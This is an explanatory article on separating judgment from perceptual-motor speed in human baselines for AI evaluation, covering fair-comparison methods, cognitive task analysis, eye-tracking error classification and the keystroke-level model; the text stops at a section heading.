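# Separating speed from judgment when human performance is the baseline for AI

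## Deciding what the comparison with people is meant to show

A human baseline is people's measured performance on a task, which researchers compare with an AI system's score. Claims that a system is "near human" or "superhuman" depend on such baselines, in fields as different as video games, software engineering and medicine. The human score reflects both judgment, which is the quality of the actions a person chooses given the information available, and perceptual-motor speed, which is how quickly and accurately the person takes in a display and carries out the chosen action. Computers can read data and issue commands in a fraction of the time people need, while large AI models may take many seconds to produce an answer, so a gap between raw scores can come from differences in judgment or in speed. Psychologists and human-factors researchers, who study how people work with equipment, have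 methods for separating judgment from speed, many of them older than modern AI. They interview experts about their decisions, add up keystroke times, measure reactions and pointing movements, and fit mathematical models to response times.

In a hypothetical test, a railway simulator presents 100 trains, one at a time, and allows three seconds to send each onto the right track. A human dispatcher needs on average 0.8 seconds to find the train on the display and read its destination, 1.2 seconds to choose a track, and one second to move the pointer to the switch and click. She picks the right track for 95 trains, but clicks too late for 35 of those, so she scores 60. A program receives each destination as a line of data, throws the switch with a software command and is never late. It picks the right track for 90 trains and scores 90. The program wins by 30 points although the dispatcher chose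 the right track more often, and a limit of four seconds might well have reversed the result. Speed and judgment are harder to separate in real data, because a person who runs out of time often leaves no record of what she would have chosen.

Small changes in what people may look at, and for how long, change real human baselines. In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected answers from 153 people to 960 questions about images. People choosing between two answers were right 66.9% of the time when the image vanished after 80 milliseconds and the question came afterwards, and 81.0% of the time when they read the question first and looked for as long as they liked. Of 20 AI models that answered the same questions, 13 beat the people who had only a glimpse and 6 beat the people who took their time. Published baselines rarely include enough detail to tell which kind of human score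 a model has beaten. Kang and colleagues found that 52 of 101 reports introducing benchmarks of this type had no human baseline, and only one of the other 49 gave a time limit for the people who took the test.

### Competence and performance

Linguists and psychologists have long used Noam Chomsky's distinction between competence, which is what a system knows, and performance, which is what it does when it has to use that knowledge. Native speakers of English sometimes say "swimmed" even though they know how to conjugate the verb. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argued that research on machines had neglected the distinction, and illustrated it with two cases from the study of infants and animals. Babies stare longer at an object that floats without support than at one that rests on a surface, so they probably drop their toys because their hands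 are clumsy, not because they don't know that things fall. Chimpanzees do not learn to speak, perhaps because they have the wrong vocal tract, so researchers taught one of them, Nim Chimpsky, American Sign Language. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar. Removing a constraint on performance can therefore reveal a similarity to adult humans, as it did with the infants, or show that a difference remains, as it did with Nim.

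Saying that an AI system "knows" something invites argument. *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) offers more neutral terms. Performance is how closely a system's behaviour meets a standard of success on a task, and competence is its computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. Someone still has to decide which conditions are ideal, and *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?* (Buckner, 2021) warns that people can construe a competence in different ways, so that a disagreement over values passes for one over facts. For example, the dispatcher's slow mouse hand is an obstacle to showing her competence if that competence is choosing tracks, but her hand speed is part of the competence if it is keeping trains moving.

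Firestone calls a comparison "species-fair" when success does not depend on constraints irrelevant to the ability in question, and he describes three ways to make one, each with an experiment on image recognition. The first is to place human limits on the machine. Image classifiers make absurd mistakes on pictures with alterations too faint for people to notice, which seems to show that they see very differently from people. One team put a model of the human retina in front of the classifiers and searched for alterations that would still fool them. For the classifiers to label a cat as a dog, the picture now needed features that looked doglike to people as well, and people who saw it only briefly also called it a dog.

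Researchers can also give people the same limits as machines. Some classifiers confidently label meaningless patterns as a crossword puzzle or a school bus, but they cannot answer "none of these". When people had to choose from the same kind of list, they agreed with the machine more often than chance would predict. Finally, researchers can adapt the task to each side. People can recognise an object from a small piece of a photograph, but their accuracy drops sharply once the piece shrinks past a critical size. The accuracy of neural networks seemed to decline gradually, but the pieces used to test them came from experiments on people. When another team chose the pieces using the networks' own responses, the networks' accuracy showed the same sharp drop.

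None of these removes a human limit, which is often the most natural thing to try when the limit is speed. Madan (2020), in *Considerations for Comparing Video Game AI Agents with Humans*, proposes letting people play with tools that slow the game and allow them to time each button press to the frame. In the Atari game Seaquest, the record for ordinary play was 276,510 points when he wrote, and players with such tools had reached the maximum of 999,999. Better-timed button presses don't explain all of that difference, because a player who slows the game also gains time to think. The tools therefore remove two limits at once, and whether that is acceptable depends on what the comparison is for.

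### Four claims that sound alike

The claim that the railway program "beats human dispatchers" could mean that the program gets more trains onto the right track in a normal shift. It could also mean that the program chooses better than a dispatcher with the same information and the same time to think, or better than one who can take all day, or that it routes more trains per hour or per dollar. Each of these could be true while the others are false, and each needs a different human baseline.

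A comparison meant to show performance under working conditions should keep every limit people have on the job, including those of their eyes and hands, their usual software, deadlines and fatigue. It should remove only the handicaps that the test itself adds, such as an unfamiliar keyboard or a ban on the usual tools. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), in which AI systems build software agents for business tasks, comes close to this. Two people attempted each task with a soft limit of four hours. They could question the same simulated client as the AI system and use an AI coding assistant, as many programmers now do. The AI system trailed the better of the two human attempts on most tasks. However, two people per task is a small baseline, and the AI system's figure is the mean of three successful builds, so any failed builds do not lower it.

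The claim about equal information and time is narrower and harder to test. The comparison should keep limits of memory, attention and pace of thinking, because they belong to how people decide, but exclude the time spent searching the display and working the controls. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a framework from Google DeepMind, ask that people do the tasks under the same conditions as the AI system, with the same instructions, response format and tools. That is sound advice, but when the dispatcher and the program each get three seconds, she has only 1.2 seconds to think. Equal information is just as hard to ensure. At most two people in five answered one image question in *HumanVQA* correctly under any viewing condition, while 13 of 14 models of one type got it right. The target may have been too small for people to make out on a screen of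 fixed size.

An experiment with two programs shows how to hold time equal. Shin, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Decision Time from Decision Quality in the Real-Time Gap*, trained a small program to imitate a scripted player of the shooting game Doom and found that it hit less often than the script. They then made the script wait, before every move, for as long as the learned program's server took to answer. The gap in accuracy now splits in two:

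total gap = (script without delay − script with delay) + (script with delay − learned program)

The first bracket is the loss from waiting, and the second is the loss from worse decisions. In three studies on one computer, waiting reduced performance by 6.5 to 8.7 percentage points and worse decisions reduced it by 6.3 to 8.6. On another computer, which almost never skipped a moment of the game, waiting had no measurable effect, but worse decisions still reduced performance by 5.6 points. So about half of the apparent poor play on the first computer had to do with timing on that machine. The method needs a player who can act under someone else's delay, which is easy to arrange for a script but takes more care with a person.

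If the claim is about decisions with unlimited time, the comparison should remove the time limit, along with fatigue and the strain of holding everything in memory, by letting people rest, take notes and zoom in. It then tests knowledge and the ability to reason with it. The machine needs the same freedom, and telling it that time is unlimited is not enough. The engineering benchmark *OWE-Bench* (2026) includes a test that changed only the time limit stated to one model, Claude Opus 5.5. The model stopped sooner when the stated limit was four hours, often after about one hour on an aircraft design task, although no run reached its limit. Another model, GLM-5.3, worked for the same amount of time and scored the same whether the stated limit was eight hours or sixteen.

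A time limit chosen for practical reasons can also determine whether people or AI agents come out ahead. In the long programming contests that *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) covers, human contestants kept improving after the agents' progress had flattened, so a later cut-off shifts the advantage from the agents to the people. However, only one contest puts people and agents on the same clock, and human time is counted from the first submission, which leaves out any earlier thinking. In the contests with separate clocks, the human curves come from the top 10 and top 50 entrants, so ordinary programmers may not show the same continued improvement.

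A comparison of output per hour or per dollar includes all the human limits, even slow hands, because an employer pays for that time too. It also includes the machine's waiting time, fees and failed attempts. *Gym-Anything-RT* (Aggarwal and Welleck, 2026) contains 100 short computer games that keep running while the player thinks. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 9% of them at the hardest level and spent 7.2 minutes and $4.50 per attempt, or 80 minutes and $50 per game solved. One of the two authors, who had not seen the games before, solved 9 of a random 20 at 2.2 minutes each, or about five minutes per game solved. This is a small sample from one person, but the sixteen-to-one ratio is large enough to allow for considerable error. Costs also vary between AI systems. *cua-speedrun* (2026), which times AI agents that operate a computer through its screen, includes two with almost the same task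 time, one costing $0.11 per task and the other $0.71. The cheaper one matched the highest score. A claim about cost therefore has to name the exact system and its settings.

### Which differences count as unfair

*Leveling the Playing Field* (Canaan, Salge and colleagues, 2019), a paper from games research, gives the fullest list of ways a contest between people and machines can be unfair. It distinguishes seven dimensions of fairness. Reaction speed falls under the output dimension, and two other dimensions also involve speed.

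| Dimension | What may differ between the players | Concerns speed? |
|---|---|---|
| Input | What each can see, and the scrolling or clicking it takes to see it | Partly: looking things up costs a person time |
| Output | Available actions, reaction speed, strength and precision | Yes, directly |
| Experience | Time spent on this game and on similar ones | No |
| Knowledge | Material compiled by others, such as books of chess openings | No |
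| Compute | Processing power, energy use, positions searched, cost | Partly: more calculation fits into the same seconds |
| Psychological | Fear, joy, mental fatigue | Only indirectly |
| Common sense | Everyday knowledge, such as that coins are worth collecting | No |

Canaan and colleagues observe that organisers of contests among people mostly regulate input and output, through weight classes or bans on certain substances. Players are free to use their other advantages, and someone who knows more openings or calculates further ahead is praised for it, while people may consider the same advantages unfair in a machine. Board games largely avoid the problem of speed, since a human helper could place the stones for the Go program AlphaGo without anyone thinking it a worse player. Canaan and colleagues conclude that complete fairness in all seven respects would require an artificial system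 essentially equivalent to a flesh-and-blood human. They do not think this makes comparisons worthless, but whoever runs one has to choose which differences to remove, since the general aim of fairness does not determine which ones.

A serious objection to removing speed from the comparison is that speed is a real capability, and slowing a machine until it resembles a person throws away part of what makes it useful. Canaan and colleagues report a version of this objection from the debate over AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, and grant that a rate of action that looks unfair in a game could be extremely desirable in practical work. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) includes speed in its score for general intelligence. It divides speed into ten abilities, including reaction time and simple arithmetic, each worth 1% of the total. The baseline is the average well-educated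 adult, and excessive "thinking" time on a simple task counts toward the time limit. Burnell and colleagues would also measure response speed, since a self-driving car has to notice a hazard in time to respond. But they leave it off their list of ten cognitive faculties because it depends partly on hardware and network connections.

Much of this disagreement goes away once someone states what the comparison is meant to show. On the common view that Canaan and colleagues describe, a contest is unfair when circumstances that should not affect the game favour one side. Giving stronger players more chess pieces would be unfair because strength should not affect chess, but it is fair for weightlifting to favour the strong. Speed likewise belongs in a comparison of results at work or output per dollar, so slowing the machine down would spoil the measurement. A comparison of decisions has to remove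 the machine's speed advantage, or it may show only what was already obvious. Madan writes that "none would be surprised" if the finding were only that AI agents have superhuman reaction times and precision.

The speed of thinking itself remains in dispute. Burnell and colleagues regard processing speed as at least partly cognitive, because how fast someone solves a problem depends on the strategy they use and on how well they connect the problem with what they know. That seems right, and it is a reason to count thinking time when people and AI are compared at equal time. When an experienced dispatcher sees the right track at a glance, her speed is evidence about her judgment, but the second she then spends moving the mouse is not.

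### Errors in both directions

A careless comparison with people usually overstates the ability of a fast game-playing program, but it often understates that of today's large language models. In the games of Aggarwal and Welleck, GPT-6 Astra's score rose from 9% to 57% when the same games ran 64 times slower, and to 75% when they paused until the model had acted. Extra reasoning helped little in the live games, where going from the lowest to the highest reasoning setting tested raised the score from 8% to 9%, compared with 58% to 66% on versions that did not require real-time play. Slow responses are common. *The World Won't Wait* (2026), another test with a running clock, reports that GPT-6.1-sol typically takes between 5 and 31 seconds to respond, depending on the game, while Snake advances every two thirds of a second. A reader who saw only live scores might conclude that such models cannot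 work out the games. Comparing Astra's 75% with the human author's 45% would be the opposite mistake, because the author had to play live.

Millière and Rathkopf call the first of these mistakes "auxiliary oversight", the assumption that a language model that fails a test of some competence must lack that competence. One cause they list is a limit on computation at the moment of answering, since the same model can fail a problem and then solve it when allowed to write out a longer chain of reasoning. Another is unequal preparation. In one study people beat language models at keeping subject and verb in agreement across nested clauses, but only the people had received instructions, practice and feedback. When a later researcher put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better. Millière and Rathkopf also describe "mechanistic chauvinism", which discounts a machine's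 success because it works differently from a person. A general method of addition is real competence even if no human adds that way, whereas a giant table of memorised sums is not. By that standard, the railway program's choices would count as good judgment if they held up on new timetables, however it reached them.

The human side of the comparison can be wrong too. Buckner uses "anthropofabulation" for the habit of scoring other minds against an exaggerated picture of human ability, which leaves out how much people depend on favourable circumstances. His examples from animal research include tests in which children sat in a caregiver's lap while chimpanzees faced strangers behind Plexiglas. In AI evaluation, the published human score on V\*, a benchmark about small details in large images, is 98.95%, but the best result Kang and colleagues got from people in their own study, who could not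 zoom in, was 60.6%. The two figures also come from different question sets and answer formats. Either might be the right standard, depending on whether the claim is about people who can zoom in.

The human baseline can also be too low. In the Atari work that Madan criticises, the baseline appears to have come from a single games tester, who scored 20,182 points at Seaquest. A program could have scored thirteen times as many points and still trailed the best ordinary player.

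## Finding the decisions in an expert's work

The railway dispatcher's three seconds were already divided into finding the train, choosing a track and clicking the switch. Real jobs are rarely divided so clearly, and people who do them well often struggle to say where the decisions are. Cognitive task analysis uses interviews and observation to find those decisions. Psychologists use it mainly to improve training and equipment, but medical researchers use it too. *The use of cognitive task analysis in clinical and health services research* (Swaby, Shu and colleagues, 2022) found 80 studies from 13 countries that used it to learn how clinicians decide. Researchers comparing people with an AI system can use it to identify which parts of a task call for judgment, and therefore what a test of judgment should score.

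### From a job to a list of decisions

The analyst begins by choosing cases and experts, normally just a handful of experts. *Assessing the teaching of procedural skills* (Sullivan, Ortega and colleagues, 2008) cites two to five as the range in other fields, and *Applied Cognitive Task Analysis (ACTA) Methodology* (Militello, Hutton and colleagues, 1997) recommends three to five. Choosing experts who do the same job matters at least as much as how many there are. Militello and colleagues asked two Navy instructors in electronic warfare, which includes identifying threats from their signals, to rate changes that novice interviewers had proposed to a training manual. The instructors agreed on the importance of only 34.2% of the changes. They had served on different types of ship, where the work can be very different, and an AI system that met one instructor's standard could easily have failed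 the other's.

The cases should include hard ones, because routine cases reveal few decisions. They don't have to be realistic. Militello and colleagues were surprised to find that a paper exercise with maps can work as well as an elaborate simulation if the situation is challenging. But a set of only hard cases would misrepresent ordinary work, so a researcher who also wants to use the cases for a human baseline has to add routine ones.

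Next, the expert breaks the task into steps. Militello and colleagues allow only three to six at this stage, to keep the interview from getting too detailed, and then ask which ones require thought. In those steps, the analyst looks for decision points, where a competent person could have done something else. For each one, the analyst records what the expert noticed, what the options were, why the expert chose as they did, and what a beginner would probably have got wrong. One fire commander described an explosion in a row of offices. Beginners learn to start at the source and work outwards, but the commander would search the office areas first, because people were most likely to be there. One cue was the safety data sheets, which list dangerous chemicals on the site.

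Other experts then check the result. If several of them work through the same scenario, the analyst can also see where more than one action is acceptable. An answer key that allows only one action in those places would score good judgment as a mistake.

### Four methods and their costs

Analysts can collect this material in several ways, and often combine them.

| Method | What it brings out | What it costs | Main weakness |
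|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical task analysis | Phases, steps and their order | A few experts and video of the work | Gives actions but few reasons |
| Critical decision method | Cues, options and reasons in a real past incident | Long interviews and a highly trained interviewer | Relies on memory of the incident |
| Applied cognitive task analysis | Hard steps, cues, strategies and beginners' errors | About three hours per expert, plus a day's training for the interviewer | Less detail about each incident |
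| Thinking aloud | What the expert attends to at the time | Recording, transcription and coding | Talking can slow or change the work |

Hierarchical task analysis splits a job into parts and those parts into smaller ones. In *Joint EAES-SAGES framework for developing procedure-specific surgical quality assessment tools*, two to four surgeons do this from detailed video. The same surgeons then watch more videos and list the knowledge, skills and likely errors for each step, which takes about a month. These lists guide the cognitive task analysis interviews.

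In the critical decision method, the expert recalls a difficult incident and the interviewer draws up a timeline. They then go back over it, and at each turning point the interviewer asks what the expert saw, expected and considered. This method gives the richest accounts, but interviewers need a long apprenticeship to do it well. Militello (2026), in *The Design, Development, and Application of Cognitive Task Analysis Methods*, describes applied cognitive task analysis as an attempt to simplify such methods for people without that training. It consists of the broad diagram of steps, a set of questions about known features of expertise (such as noticing what others miss, or improvising), and an interview about a simulated case. Graduate students new to the method learned it in workshops totaling eight hours. An experienced instructor judged that 95% of what they then recorded about firefighting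 was information only experienced people would be likely to know.

Thinking aloud avoids the problem of memory, because the expert talks while working. Psychologists distinguish between voicing thoughts and explaining them. Asking for explanations is riskier, because it makes people look for reasons they would not otherwise have looked for, and they may then choose differently. Voicing thoughts is less likely to change the choice, but it still takes time, and a surgeon in an emergency or a player in a fast game has little to spare. Times recorded while experts think aloud therefore don't belong in a human baseline. To find out whether talking also changed the decisions, a researcher can have the same people do matched tasks in silence and compare the errors.

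Finding the decisions in an expert's work is slow. Sullivan and colleagues cite 30 to 35 hours of effort for each hour of expertise a trained analyst captures, and they estimate that their own analysis of one medical procedure took about 30 hours.

### What experts leave out

Experts' written descriptions of their work leave out most of the decisions, although such descriptions would be much easier to get. Much of the evidence comes from studies of surgeons, several by the educational psychologist Richard Clark and his colleagues.

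Sullivan, Clark and colleagues filmed three surgeons, all known as outstanding teachers, as they taught a colonoscopy, an examination of the large bowel with a flexible camera. The researchers told them to think aloud and be as thorough as possible. An analyst later went through the films with each surgeon, asking probing questions, and compiled a checklist from the answers. While teaching, the surgeons had mentioned 43%, 38% and 25% of the decision points on that list, which included judging how hard they could push without causing harm. They had named 46% to 61% of the essential steps, but explained how to carry out only 26% to 50%.

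Two later studies found omissions of similar size. In *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014), three experts taught an emergency procedure for opening an airway through the neck and left out on average 73% of the decision steps and 51% of the action steps. In *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures* (Clark, Pugh and colleagues, 2012), ten trauma surgeons described how to place a temporary tube in a damaged leg artery. Four did so from memory, five with instruments and visual aids to hand, and one in a full cognitive task analysis interview. The first nine omitted nearly 70% of the necessary decision steps, and the tenth surgeon's account was about 70% more complete and accurate than theirs. Because only one surgeon had the full interview, it is unclear how much of the advantage came from the method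 rather than the surgeon.

The usual explanation for these omissions is that long practice makes a skill automatic, so the expert no longer has conscious access to its parts. But a surgeon may also leave out a decision because it did not arise with that patient or seemed too obvious to mention. The colonoscopy and airway studies also used the interviews to help draw up the lists for scoring the surgeons' descriptions, so the method being tested supplied part of the standard. Each study is also small. Even so, the reported omissions range from 57% to 75%, and only a large error would make them small enough for a test designer to ignore. An answer key built from experts' own descriptions may leave out most of the decisions that make them expert, and an AI system could then match the key without performing as well as the experts.

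Prompting helps experts describe more of their steps, but not all of them. In the airway study, the experts described 44% of the 46 listed steps unprompted and 66% after prompting, so even a good interview with one expert missed about a third. If three experts each missed a third independently, all three would miss only about 4% of the steps (0.34 × 0.34 × 0.34). But their omissions are unlikely to be independent, because the steps that practice has made automatic for one surgeon are probably automatic for the others. Three interviews will therefore miss more than 4% of the steps, though far fewer than one interview does.

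The best evidence that the recovered steps matter comes from teaching. A meta-analysis across many fields compared training based on cognitive task analysis with training whose content came from other sources. Trainees taught from a cognitive task analysis scored higher by an average of 0.871 standard deviations (Hedges's g). If scores follow a bell curve, the average trainee in this group would outscore about 81% of the comparison group. The benefit varied substantially with the method of analysis and the training setting. Edwards, Coombs and colleagues (2021), in *Cognitive task analysis-based training in surgery*, examined the same question for surgery alone, using both randomised trials and observational studies of what novices knew or how well they operated. Such results show that the lists contain something worth learning, but not that they are complete, since trainees can still learn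 more from an incomplete list than from a textbook.

### Whether two analysts find the same decisions

A list of decisions is of limited use for a benchmark if another analyst would have produced a different one. Most studies give little information about how well analysts agree. Sullivan and colleagues used one analyst and acknowledge that they could not measure agreement.

Militello and colleagues did measure agreement, but mainly for an easier task. Two people sorted the interviewers' entries into types of thinking, such as diagnosis or planning, and agreed on 74% of a sample. Coders agreed on 81% of the firefighting entries when sorting them into three parts of the commander's job. Some of that agreement would occur by chance. The largest part, sizing up the fire, accounted for 62% of the entries from students trained in the method. If two coders randomly assigned 62% of entries to that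 part and divided the rest evenly between the other two, they would agree 46% of the time. On that assumption, agreement beyond chance (kappa) is (0.81 − 0.46) / (1 − 0.46), or about 0.65 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

Analysts may sort entries consistently without finding the same ones. Militello and colleagues tried to count how many entries the students had in common but gave up because the wording varied too much. One student might write "look of the smoke" and another "color and movement of smoke", and coders could not reliably tell whether these were the same item. On an informal reading, most students had not produced identical lists. They were beginners and each had only two interviews, so experienced analysts would probably overlap more, though this is a guess.

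The same evaluation found few differences between students who used the structured method and students who interviewed experts in their own way. The groups were small, with 23 students across two fields, and both groups had attended an introductory lecture on what cognitive task analysis looks for. The exact questions may matter less than knowing to look for decisions. A sensible precaution for a human–AI comparison is to have two analysts agree on how detailed an entry should be, work separately from the same recordings, and then let an expert settle any differences.

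### Evidence from eye movements

Interviews also can't reliably establish where an expert looked, even with better questions. *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception* (Wu and Wolfe, 2019) describes an experiment in which people viewed a scene for three seconds and then clicked on 12 places where they thought they had looked. They did no better than when they guessed where someone else would have looked. An expert's account of what she looked at therefore needs checking against a recording of her gaze. In *Getting inside the expert head* (2018), four trauma team leaders wore eye-tracking glasses during ten resuscitations, and researchers interviewed them afterwards while they watched video of their own gaze.

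Gaze records can also help explain mistakes. In 1978 Harold Kundel, Calvin Nodine and Dennis Carmody recorded the eye movements of clinicians searching chest X-rays for lung nodules, small spots that can be a sign of cancer. They divided the missed nodules into three classes by dwell time, the length of time the eyes rested on or near the nodule. According to *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation*, a miss was a search error if the reader never looked within 2.8 degrees of the nodule, about the width of one and a half thumbs at arm's length. It was a recognition error if the reader looked for less than 600 milliseconds, on the assumption that the reader had not picked out the nodule from its background. If the reader looked for longer, it was a decision error, in which the reader had noticed something and wrongly dismissed it. About 30% of the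 misses were search errors, 25% recognition errors and 45% decision errors.

A reader who studies a nodule and dismisses it has misjudged it, but a reader who leaves part of the film unsearched may have had slow eyes, too little time, or poor judgment about where to look. Radiologists' skill includes knowing which areas to skip. In one study that Wu and Wolfe report, radiologists searched only 26% of the lung tissue on average, yet that part contained 75% of the nodules. When Carmody and his colleagues showed films in six separate sections to ensure fuller coverage, readers found no more nodules and raised 37% more false alarms.

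Good evidence supports the idea that readers often see a nodule and reject it. In *Finding lung nodules with and without comparative visual scanning*, Carmody, Nodine and Kundel (1981) recorded the eye movements of four radiologists as they searched ten images, six of which contained a nodule. In 86% of cases where a radiologist looked at a nodule but did not report it, their eyes had moved to another part of the film and come back. Only 1.7% of eye movements on normal films followed that pattern. The radiologists were apparently comparing the suspicious spot with normal anatomy before deciding against it. Later X-ray studies support this idea. *The cognitive and perceptual processes that affect observer performance in lung cancer* reports that readers had looked at 65% of missed nodules for more than a second, and *Detection or decision errors?* concludes that most misses were decision errors.

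The cut-off is harder to defend. In another experiment, Carmody and colleagues told viewers where to look and flashed the film for between 60 and 480 milliseconds. Nodule detection stopped improving after 180 milliseconds, at about 84%. A reader may therefore have had time to see a nodule and reject it in a 400-millisecond glance, which the 1978 rule counts as a recognition error. Other researchers have set the cut-off anywhere from about half a second to a full second. Adamo, Gereke and colleagues (2021), in *From "satisfaction of search" to "subsequent search misses"*, point out that some abnormalities take longer to recognise than others, so any single cut-off will misclassify some errors. They also describe a lapse of attention that dwell time cannot identify. People who have just found one target often miss a second if they look at it 200 to 500 milliseconds later, because they are still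 processing the first.

The boundary of the search class is also uncertain. According to Wu and Wolfe, one study put the area in which readers can usefully detect a nodule at 3.5 degrees around the point of gaze, while another found that detection fell by half at 5 degrees. So a reader may have seen a nodule that is recorded as never looked at.

The 1978 proportions also do not hold for newer kinds of image. *What do we know about volumetric medical image interpretation?* reports relatively few decision errors in chest CT, where radiologists scroll through a stack of slices, and almost no search errors in a virtual flight through the colon. Even among radiologists reading the same CT scans, search errors made up 60% of misses for those who looked widely across each slice and 30% for those who kept their eyes in one area and scrolled quickly. Anyone who uses gaze to classify errors on a new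 task should measure the proportions for that task and check how much they depend on the cut-off.

### Correcting an error in a spreadsheet

Suppose a clerk keeps a sheet of monthly sales, with January to December in cells B2 to B13 and the year's total in B14. The total is 1,150, but the accounts system shows 1,280. The total's formula still stops at November because someone added December late. An analyst who watched several clerks deal with this sheet and questioned them afterwards might present the finished analysis in the following table.

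| Step | Cue | Decision | Physical action | Possible error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Notice the mismatch | 1,150 on the sheet, 1,280 in the accounts | Does the difference matter, and which figure is more reliable? | Look from one figure to the other | Puts it down to rounding |
| 2. Locate the fault | The gap of 130 equals December's sales | Which cell to inspect first? | Move the pointer to B14 and click | Rechecks all twelve entries |
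| 3. Diagnose it | The formula reads =SUM(B2:B12) | Did someone leave December out by mistake or on purpose? | Read the formula | Adds a provisional figure that a colleague had deliberately excluded |
| 4. Choose a repair | Monthly figures are sometimes revised | Correct the formula, or type 1,280 over it? | None | Types the number, so the total no longer follows later changes |
| 5. Carry it out | B14 is still selected | None for a practised user | Type =SUM(B2:B13) and press Enter | Mistypes a cell name |
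| 6. Check | B14 now shows 1,280, and column C also gained a December entry | Stop here, or look for the same fault elsewhere? | Move the pointer to C14 and click | Leaves the same fault in column C |

Most of the judgment is in steps 3, 4 and 6. A program that reads the cells as data and writes formulas by command does not need a pointer or keyboard, but it still has to work out whether December belongs in the total. To compare judgment, an evaluator should therefore give the clerk and the program the same figures and the same notes about provisional entries, and score the diagnosis, the choice of repair and the decision to check column C. A score based only on whether B14 ends up at 1,280 would not distinguish a corrected formula from a typed-in number. A typing slip in step 5 would count against the clerk in a comparison of finished work, but it is not evidence of poor judgment.

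The table contains no durations because the clerk could not recall them reliably, and thinking aloud would distort them. Step 5 is typing twelve characters and pressing Enter, so standard key-press times can give a fair estimate of its duration. There is no standard time for deciding about December, because that depends on what she knows about the sheet and her colleagues' habits.

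## Estimating the time spent on keys and pointer

The standard times for typing a formula or clicking a cell come from the keystroke-level model, which Stuart Card, Thomas Moran and Allen Newell published in 1980. They wanted software designers to be able to predict, before building a program, how long a practised user would take to do a task with it. An evaluator can apply the same calculation to a task people have already done, to estimate how much of their time they spent using the keyboard and mouse. A program that issues commands directly spends no time on this, so the estimate gives a rough upper limit on how much of its advantage comes from the time people take to type and point.

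### Adding up the actions

Card, Moran and Newell (1983), in *The Psychology of Human-Computer Interaction*, break the method for a task into elementary actions, or operators, and add up their times. With n for the number of times an operator occurs and t for the time it takes once, the formula is:

execution time = n_K t_K + n_B t_B + n_P t_P + n_H t_H + n_M t_M + T_D + T_R

| Operator | Action | Standard time |
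|---|---|---|
| K | Press a key (Shift counts as a separate press) | 0.28 s for an average typist, 0.08 to 1.20 s across all typists |
| B | Press or release a mouse button | 0.1 s |
| P | Move the pointer to a target | 1.1 s on average |
| H | Move the hands between keyboard and mouse | 0.4 s |
| M | Prepare mentally for the next step | 1.35 s |
| D | Draw straight lines with the mouse | Depends on their number and length |
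| R | Wait for the computer | Measured separately, and counted only if the user has to wait |

The original model has no B and treats a mouse click as a key press of about 0.2 seconds. Kieras (1993), in *Using the Keystroke-Level Model to Estimate Execution Times*, counts the press and the release separately but gets the same total. Pointing takes between 0.8 and 1.5 seconds, depending on the target's distance and size (Fitts's law), but the average is good enough for most screens.

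One of the book's examples is replacing a five-letter word in BRAVO, an early text editor with a mouse. A typist who needs 0.2 seconds per key reaches for the mouse (0.4 s), points to the word (1.1 s), clicks (0.2 s) and returns to the keyboard (0.4 s). She then prepares and presses R for "replace" (1.55 s), types the new word (1.0 s), and prepares and presses Escape (1.55 s). The total is 6.2 seconds. The same change takes 8.4 seconds in POET, an older kind of editor without a mouse, where she also has to type the old word.

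The hardest part is deciding where the pauses for mental preparation go. Card, Moran and Newell begin by putting an M before every key press that is not part of ordinary text or numbers, and before every pointer movement that selects a command. They then delete some of these Ms by four rules:

1. Delete the M if the user fully anticipates the action during the one before, as with a click after pointing.
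2. If several key presses form one unit, such as a command name, keep only the first M.
3. Delete the M before a redundant closing key, such as the second Return when a command needs two in a row.
4. Delete the M before a key that ends a fixed string, but keep it if the string varies from one occasion to the next.

All four rules follow from the idea that people prepare for a familiar group of actions as a whole, and so pause more often between groups than within them. In the clerk's corrected formula, =SUM(B2:B13), the rules put no pause inside the text, but they do put one before Enter because formulas vary. On a US keyboard the colon and both brackets need Shift, so typing the formula in lower case and pressing Enter takes 16 key presses, or about 4.5 seconds for an average typist.

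The number of pauses also depends on experience. In Kieras's example, dragging a file to the trash takes 3.5 seconds of physical action for anyone. He gives an experienced user two pauses and a beginner seven, because the beginner has to find each icon and check each result. At 1.2 seconds per pause, the value Kieras prefers, the beginner takes six seconds longer. If the people in a human baseline have never used the software, their scores will include many such pauses.

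### How accurate the predictions are

Card, Moran and Newell tested the model on 28 experienced users, who did 14 tasks in text editors, drawing programs and system utilities. The typical error for a single task (the root-mean-square error) was 21% of the average predicted time, but some errors were much larger. In one drawing program, copying a box took people 40% longer than predicted, while adding one took a third less time than predicted. Such errors partly cancel over several tasks, and the error was only 5% for the four editing tasks together and 6% for the five drawing tasks.

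Conditions in this experiment favoured the model. The researchers had users practise first, told them which method to use, and then discarded the 31% of attempts in which the user made a significant error other than a typing slip or used another method. Whiteside, Archer and colleagues criticised models of this kind for concentrating on "idealized performance". The criticism matters for human baselines because participants choose their own methods and their mistakes count. The model's total is therefore closer to the minimum time an ordinary participant would need than to a forecast of the time they would take.

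The time for M has a weaker basis than the other times. Card, Moran and Newell had no independent measurement of it, so they subtracted the predicted physical time from the observed time and fitted the remainder to the number of Ms. They got 1.35 seconds, with a standard deviation of 1.1 seconds. MIT's *Reading 9* (2017), a course text on interface design, points out that this is longer than any single physical operator, so a few misplaced Ms can change a prediction noticeably. The exact value matters less, since using 1.2 or 2.0 seconds instead would have raised the error only from 21% to 23%. Olson and Olson report in *The Growth of Cognitive Modeling in Human-Computer Interaction Since GOMS* that later research confirmed the basic times, and Kieras takes his value of 1.2 seconds from their work.

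When Card, Moran and Newell predicted task times from the number of key presses alone, the error was 49% of the average observed time, compared with 22% for the full model. For tasks in a drawing program that required a lot of pointing and drawing, the simpler method predicted only about a third of the time people took. So an evaluator who has only a log of key presses can't estimate well how long the physical work took, unless people did the task entirely from the keyboard.

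### What the mental operator leaves out

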